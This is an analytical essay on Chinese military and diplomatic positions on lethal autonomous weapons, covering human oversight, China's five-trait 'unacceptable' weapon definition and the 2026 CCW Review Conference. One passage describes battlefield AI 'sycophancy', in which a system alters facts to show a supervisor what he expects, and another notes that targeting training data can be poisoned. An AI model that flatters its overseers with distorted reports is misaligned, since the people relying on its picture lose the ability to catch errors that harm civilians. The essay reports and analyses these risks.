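An October 2026 article in PLA Daily begins with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Writers who favour supervision over approval make a similar argument about speed. Another contributor to the newspaper (PLA Daily, 2021) writes that the time from observing a target to acting on it fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target brought it close to real time. The contributor concludes that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look slow and dull.

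The last figure is weaker evidence for removing human approval than it seems. Drones of that kind save time because the camera and the missile are on the same aircraft, and a remote crew can still decide whether to fire. Most of the delay since 1991 came from passing information between people and units, which armies can reduce without giving up human approval. The argument for removing approval is much stronger where the threat arrives in seconds. A Chinese perspective published by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, makes this narrower case. It argues that people already have to rely on intelligent systems to fight each other in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, autonomous fighting "might be the only way out".

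The title of a PLA Daily article on command systems calls human-on-the-loop control "the development trend". According to Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022), in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, the article argues that technology will drive armies to supervise autonomous weapons and that keeping a human in the loop is an intermediate stage. On this view, operators approve each shot to make up for immature technology, and armies will stop requiring approval when the technology improves. A lawyer who considers approval necessary for distinction or precautions would need a different reason to stop requiring it, such as evidence that the weapon makes fewer mistakes without it.

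Another contributor, writing in PLA Daily (2020), contrasts the older "human in the loop" warfare with intelligent warfare that has "data in the loop", and wants people to become assistants in processing reconnaissance data. A different contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wants unmanned craft to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from crewed ones "relatively autonomously", within limits set by the task, but concedes that their autonomy is still low. Kerrigan and colleagues also describe a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy who insists that people will remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to planning and execution. That role does not necessarily include the ability to stop a particular shot.

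Some Chinese writers also see speed as a reason to keep people involved. A contributor to PLA Daily warned in May 2020 that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. If AI can pick out everything from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as a war begins, the other side has less time to respond and more reason to strike first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar fears of miscalculation and shorter warning times in 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020. These worries about war between great powers would justify human control even over a weapon that never hit a civilian.

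Human supervision can fail even when a supervisor is in place. If 20 drones in a swarm each find a target in the same minute, a lone supervisor has three seconds for each. The supervisor also sees the battlefield largely through the software. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily has called for action against AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. If a supervisor expects supply trucks and the system has learned to show him supply trucks, he will see no reason to intervene.

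### Whether obedience protects civilians

A weapon can do exactly what its commanders want and still kill people unlawfully. Suppose an officer orders a drone swarm to destroy a town's water plant, which has no military use. The drones fly where he sends them, hit the target he chose, and would have turned back if he had told them to. The attack violates international humanitarian law even though the Party has kept control of its forces.

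Control for the Party's sake also protects civilians from some accidents. A commission that fears losing control of its machines will want reliable recall signals, secure software and tests for unexpected behaviour, which also make a drone less likely to attack a village by accident. China's defence ministry gives "technological runaway" as its reason for keeping weapons under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But Mako points out in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that a system with some human involvement may still fail to distinguish civilians or take feasible precautions.

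Obedience and precautions conflict when the weapon detects something its commander hasn't seen. For example, jamming might cut a drone's link just as people in civilian clothes walk up to its target. Engineers who care most about obedience might have the drone complete its last order, while those who care most about precautions would have it break off. Yuan, Ma and Yue demand that robots be able to stop an attack, which supports breaking off, but this leaves open whether a robot may stop when its commander wants it to continue. Customary IHL requires soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A machine built for complete obedience can't refuse, so the officer at the water plant would need no one else's cooperation.

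Zhang and Yang identify three dilemmas, which concern distinction, proportionality and responsibility. A weapon's obedience to orders helps mainly with responsibility, because its actions can be traced to whoever gave the order. Obedience does not help a sensor tell a civilian from a fighter, or help a commander judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

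## China's proposal to ban only "unacceptable" weapons

China has said since 2016 that it would support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty it describes would ban very few of them. At the CCW's review conference that December, its delegation backed a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In a position paper of April 2018, China defined LAWS by five characteristics that few if any existing weapons could have. The same month, its diplomats told the GGE that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but they did not ask for a ban on developing them.

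In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a broader paper on military AI to the next review conference. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li called for international rules and said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority".

China made its fullest statement on the weapons themselves the following summer, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). In 2018 China had used the five characteristics to define LAWS as a whole, so a weapon with only four of them didn't count as LAWS. In 2022 it used the same five to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. The proposed ban covered no more weapons than before, but China now also wanted states to regulate the rest, which it called "acceptable".

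### A drone that can turn back

A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In this example, the drone picks its own targets by comparing its camera images with stored images of military vehicles. Its software doesn't change after launch, and an operator can call it back until the final dive.

| Trait | What China means by it | The munition |
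|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Has it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably lacks it, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Lacks it until the final dive |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | Lacks it, since it looks for military vehicles |
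| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Lacks it |

Whether the ban covers the munition depends on how many of the five traits a weapon must have to be prohibited. Gerald Mako, in a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, reads the list as requiring all five. The wording supports his reading, since China suggests a treaty to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics" and never proposes banning a system with fewer.

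The wording of the ban itself is clear enough, but the list of traits that make a system unacceptable is ambiguous. It says these traits "should include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that other traits might also make a weapon unacceptable. It could equally mean that a weapon must have at least all five and that states may require a sixth, which would make the category narrower still. The July version, China (2022), is marked as an unofficial translation, so the grammar of that phrase is weak evidence for either reading.

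The munition therefore falls well outside the ban. A weapon that lacks any one of the traits is not prohibited, so adding a recall button or freezing the software before launch would be enough to exempt it.

A weapon that falls outside the ban isn't automatically acceptable. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also be secure, credible, reliable and manageable, and comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Mako says the remaining weapons can use autonomy freely if there is "appropriate" human involvement, which makes these conditions sound looser than they are. Taken literally, "at any time" would mean that the munition fails this requirement during its final dive and whenever an enemy jams its radio link.

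China proposes no rule for weapons that fit neither of its two categories, such as a missile that never learns and that nobody can recall. The ban doesn't cover this missile because it lacks one of the five traits, the ability to learn, and it doesn't count as acceptable because nobody can suspend it.

Suppose the radio link works and the munition is over a town. Its stored images include a type of army lorry, and an aid agency in the town has bought several of these lorries second-hand and painted them white. The munition dives into one. The operator could have recalled it, but the software had labelled the lorry military and he was watching eleven other drones. If the commander knew about the agency's lorries, or could easily have found out, sending the munition there probably breached the duty to take precautions.

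China could reply that the attack wasn't acceptable, because acceptable systems comply with IHL, but that only restates the law the commander has already broken. China also leaves countries to "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism", so the launching state would be the first to judge whether the munition met the conditions.

China's treatment of reconnaissance makes this problem worse. It lists observation as the first link in a weapon's "killing chain", yet it gives intelligence and reconnaissance drones as examples of autonomy that, in its view, falls outside that chain and raises no humanitarian concerns. If a scouting drone reports the white lorry as an army vehicle and a crewed aircraft destroys the lorry, the autonomous part of the operation caused the mistake.

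### What the ban would add

IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a device that kills regardless of its target can't lawfully be used anywhere there might be civilians, whether or not it can learn or be switched off. China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons that kill indiscriminately and also have four other traits, so it would cover almost nothing that an army may lawfully use today.

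China's proposed ban could still be useful. The blinding-laser protocol, China's model, forbids states to transfer the weapons as well as to use them, and a similar clause would cover exporters. Lawyers who review new weapons first ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, and a specific treaty would give them a definite answer. But it would help them little with evidence, because they would still have to prove that the weapon was indiscriminate and that it had the other traits of an "unacceptable" weapon.

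China's proposal would require armies to give up less than the ban on blinding lasers did. Lasers that blind enemy soldiers are cruel but useful, so states that renounced them gave up a useful weapon. The weapons China would ban, which nobody can stop and which attack regardless of target, endanger the army that owns them. The Chinese Communist Party has particularly little reason to want such weapons because it insists on absolute command of its forces.

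Mako thinks this is why the position suits Beijing. The threshold excludes a wide range of new capabilities, "many of which Beijing is developing", and lets China speak for humanitarian principles at little risk. Defenders of the definition can answer that weapons with all five traits may soon exist, and that banning a weapon is easier before anyone depends on it. That is a fair answer to the charge that the ban is empty, but it doesn't address Mako's point about room for China's own programmes, because a ban on future uncontrollable swarms would not restrict current loitering munitions.

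Mako infers China's motive mainly from who benefits from the definition, which is suggestive but not proof. Because the negotiations run by consensus, China may instead have proposed the smallest ban in the hope that rivals would accept it. Another possible explanation is the "many shades of grey" that Qiao-Franco and Bode describe in Chinese thinking about human–machine interaction. If diplomats, officers and engineers mean different things by control, a loose text may be the only one they can all accept.

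### Waiting for the conditions to mature

In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China supported negotiating a binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". According to Mako, this means states must first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. In a forum that works by consensus, any state that opposes a treaty can prevent those conditions from being met by withholding its agreement.

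On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling on the GGE to finish its draft elements of an instrument before the 2026 Review Conference. Mako reports that 156 states voted for it. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, doesn't mention the five traits, a ban or human control. China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS and asks that military AI comply with IHL and keep collateral casualties low. Much of the rest concerns landmines, including a promise of a "mine-free Africa". China cites two of its earlier papers on AI but not the 2022 paper that proposes the ban. These omissions may not mean that China's position has changed, because the paper covers the whole convention and Mako found the five-trait threshold unchanged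 in China's contributions to the 2025 GGE sessions.

China, like the United States, has also stayed out of at least one political declaration on responsible military AI. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a commentator named Jin attributes China's refusal partly to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use". That may be right, but the objection also applies to Beijing's own 2022 paper, which asks countries to use military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" without defining the phrase.

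### The 2026 Review Conference

The GGE finished in early September 2026 with a report that every member, including China, accepted. The group's Dutch chair told a preparatory committee the following week that the agreed elements covered a characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

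China's remarks to the committee were short and friendly. Its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The delegate also wanted states to address security and humanitarian concerns in a balanced way. In the session on LAWS, according to the transcript, China welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage, but didn't say whether that mandate should be to negotiate or only to discuss.

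Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control. Its position on human control is close to what China wrote in 2022 about national measures, but China, unlike Russia, accepts that some weapons need a new ban.

On 23 September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed the Security Council on AI. Xinhua reports that Fu opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or for deliberate attacks on civilians, and called for humans always to hold the final power of decision. This sounds stricter than the 2022 paper, which requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control but doesn't say that a person must make the final decision. But Fu didn't say which decision he meant. The loitering munition would meet his requirement if he meant the decision to send it to the town, but not if he meant the decision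 to fire at a particular lorry.

The First Committee voted again on 29 October, this time on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstentions. China did not vote against the resolution, but Løvold doesn't record whether it voted yes or abstained again.

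The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish negotiating a binding treaty within a year. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Most states backed a compromise, a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that text grew weaker over the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia objected to both expressions. By half past three, states were to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions were gone. States have until 2028, and they did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News'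 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Løvold blames Russia and the United States and doesn't mention China. The best available evidence of China's stance is second-hand. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The phrase is vague, because the same group includes European and NATO states, yet the summary also lists Britain, France and Germany as resisting a binding law.

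Still, willingness to accept a protocol in November 2026 would go a little further than waiting for conditions to mature. It may also have carried no risk for China, since Russia was certain to refuse. The final mandate doesn't guarantee a place for even the narrow prohibition that China proposed.

### Officers and diplomats

The official line and the military writings agree most closely on command. Many *PLA Daily* articles give a human commander the final say, in line with Fu's speech. Zhang and Yang at NUDT want humans and machines combined, and what they describe is close to China's acceptable category. So is what the *PLA Daily* article describes when it calls on-the-loop control the development trend, because a supervisor who can stop a weapon meets the condition that people can suspend it. Liang's prediction that unmanned systems will carry out nearly all combat is also compatible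 with the official position, as long as someone can call them off.

Hong, who debated Liang in the same column, wants a stricter rule than the diplomats do. Requiring a human "right to fire" would rule out loitering munitions, which choose when to attack. Li and Xie would go much further and prohibit all highly lethal AI weapons, but they are university professors, so their proposal shows only that a Chinese lawyer can publish a call for a wider ban than the government's.

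The technical problems described in *PLA Daily* also affect weapons that China would allow. In any munition that picks its own targets, image recognition can fail on disguised vehicles, and an enemy can poison the training data. An off switch doesn't solve these problems, because the operator has to notice the error before using it. None of these writers presents the problems as criticism of China's position in Geneva, and they may not have had that position in mind.

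The scholarly and diplomatic texts differ most on responsibility. Cai and colleagues at AMS asked about accountability for mistaken strikes, and Wu, Qiao and Chen Cong proposed answers. In its 2022 paper, China requires the people who develop and use these weapons to be trained and to obey the law, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for an unlawful attack. China has since joined the consensus on the GGE's 2026 report, which includes measures on accountability.

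The remaining AMS texts only loosely parallel China's official position. You Guangrong's warning about blurred military and non-military uses resembles China's 2022 argument that dual-use technology makes LAWS hard to define. Yao Yunzhu, a retired AMS general, shared the official hope that AI might reduce casualties among soldiers, but worried more than the diplomats did that it would make conflict more likely. Wang Yonghua doubted how well humanoid robots can perceive, but such robots would easily pass China's test if they could be shut down.

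No public evidence shows that an AMS author helped draft China's position or sat on its delegation. China submits its working papers as a state, without naming drafters. Li Song and Fu Cong, who presented its views, are diplomats. AMS does research for the Central Military Commission, so it may well have given advice that never became public.

The closest match in substance is between Cai and colleagues' fear of a machine that improves itself and the fifth trait, evolution. But China put evolution on its list in April 2018 and their article appeared in 2019, so any influence between the two texts would have run from the diplomats' text to the article.
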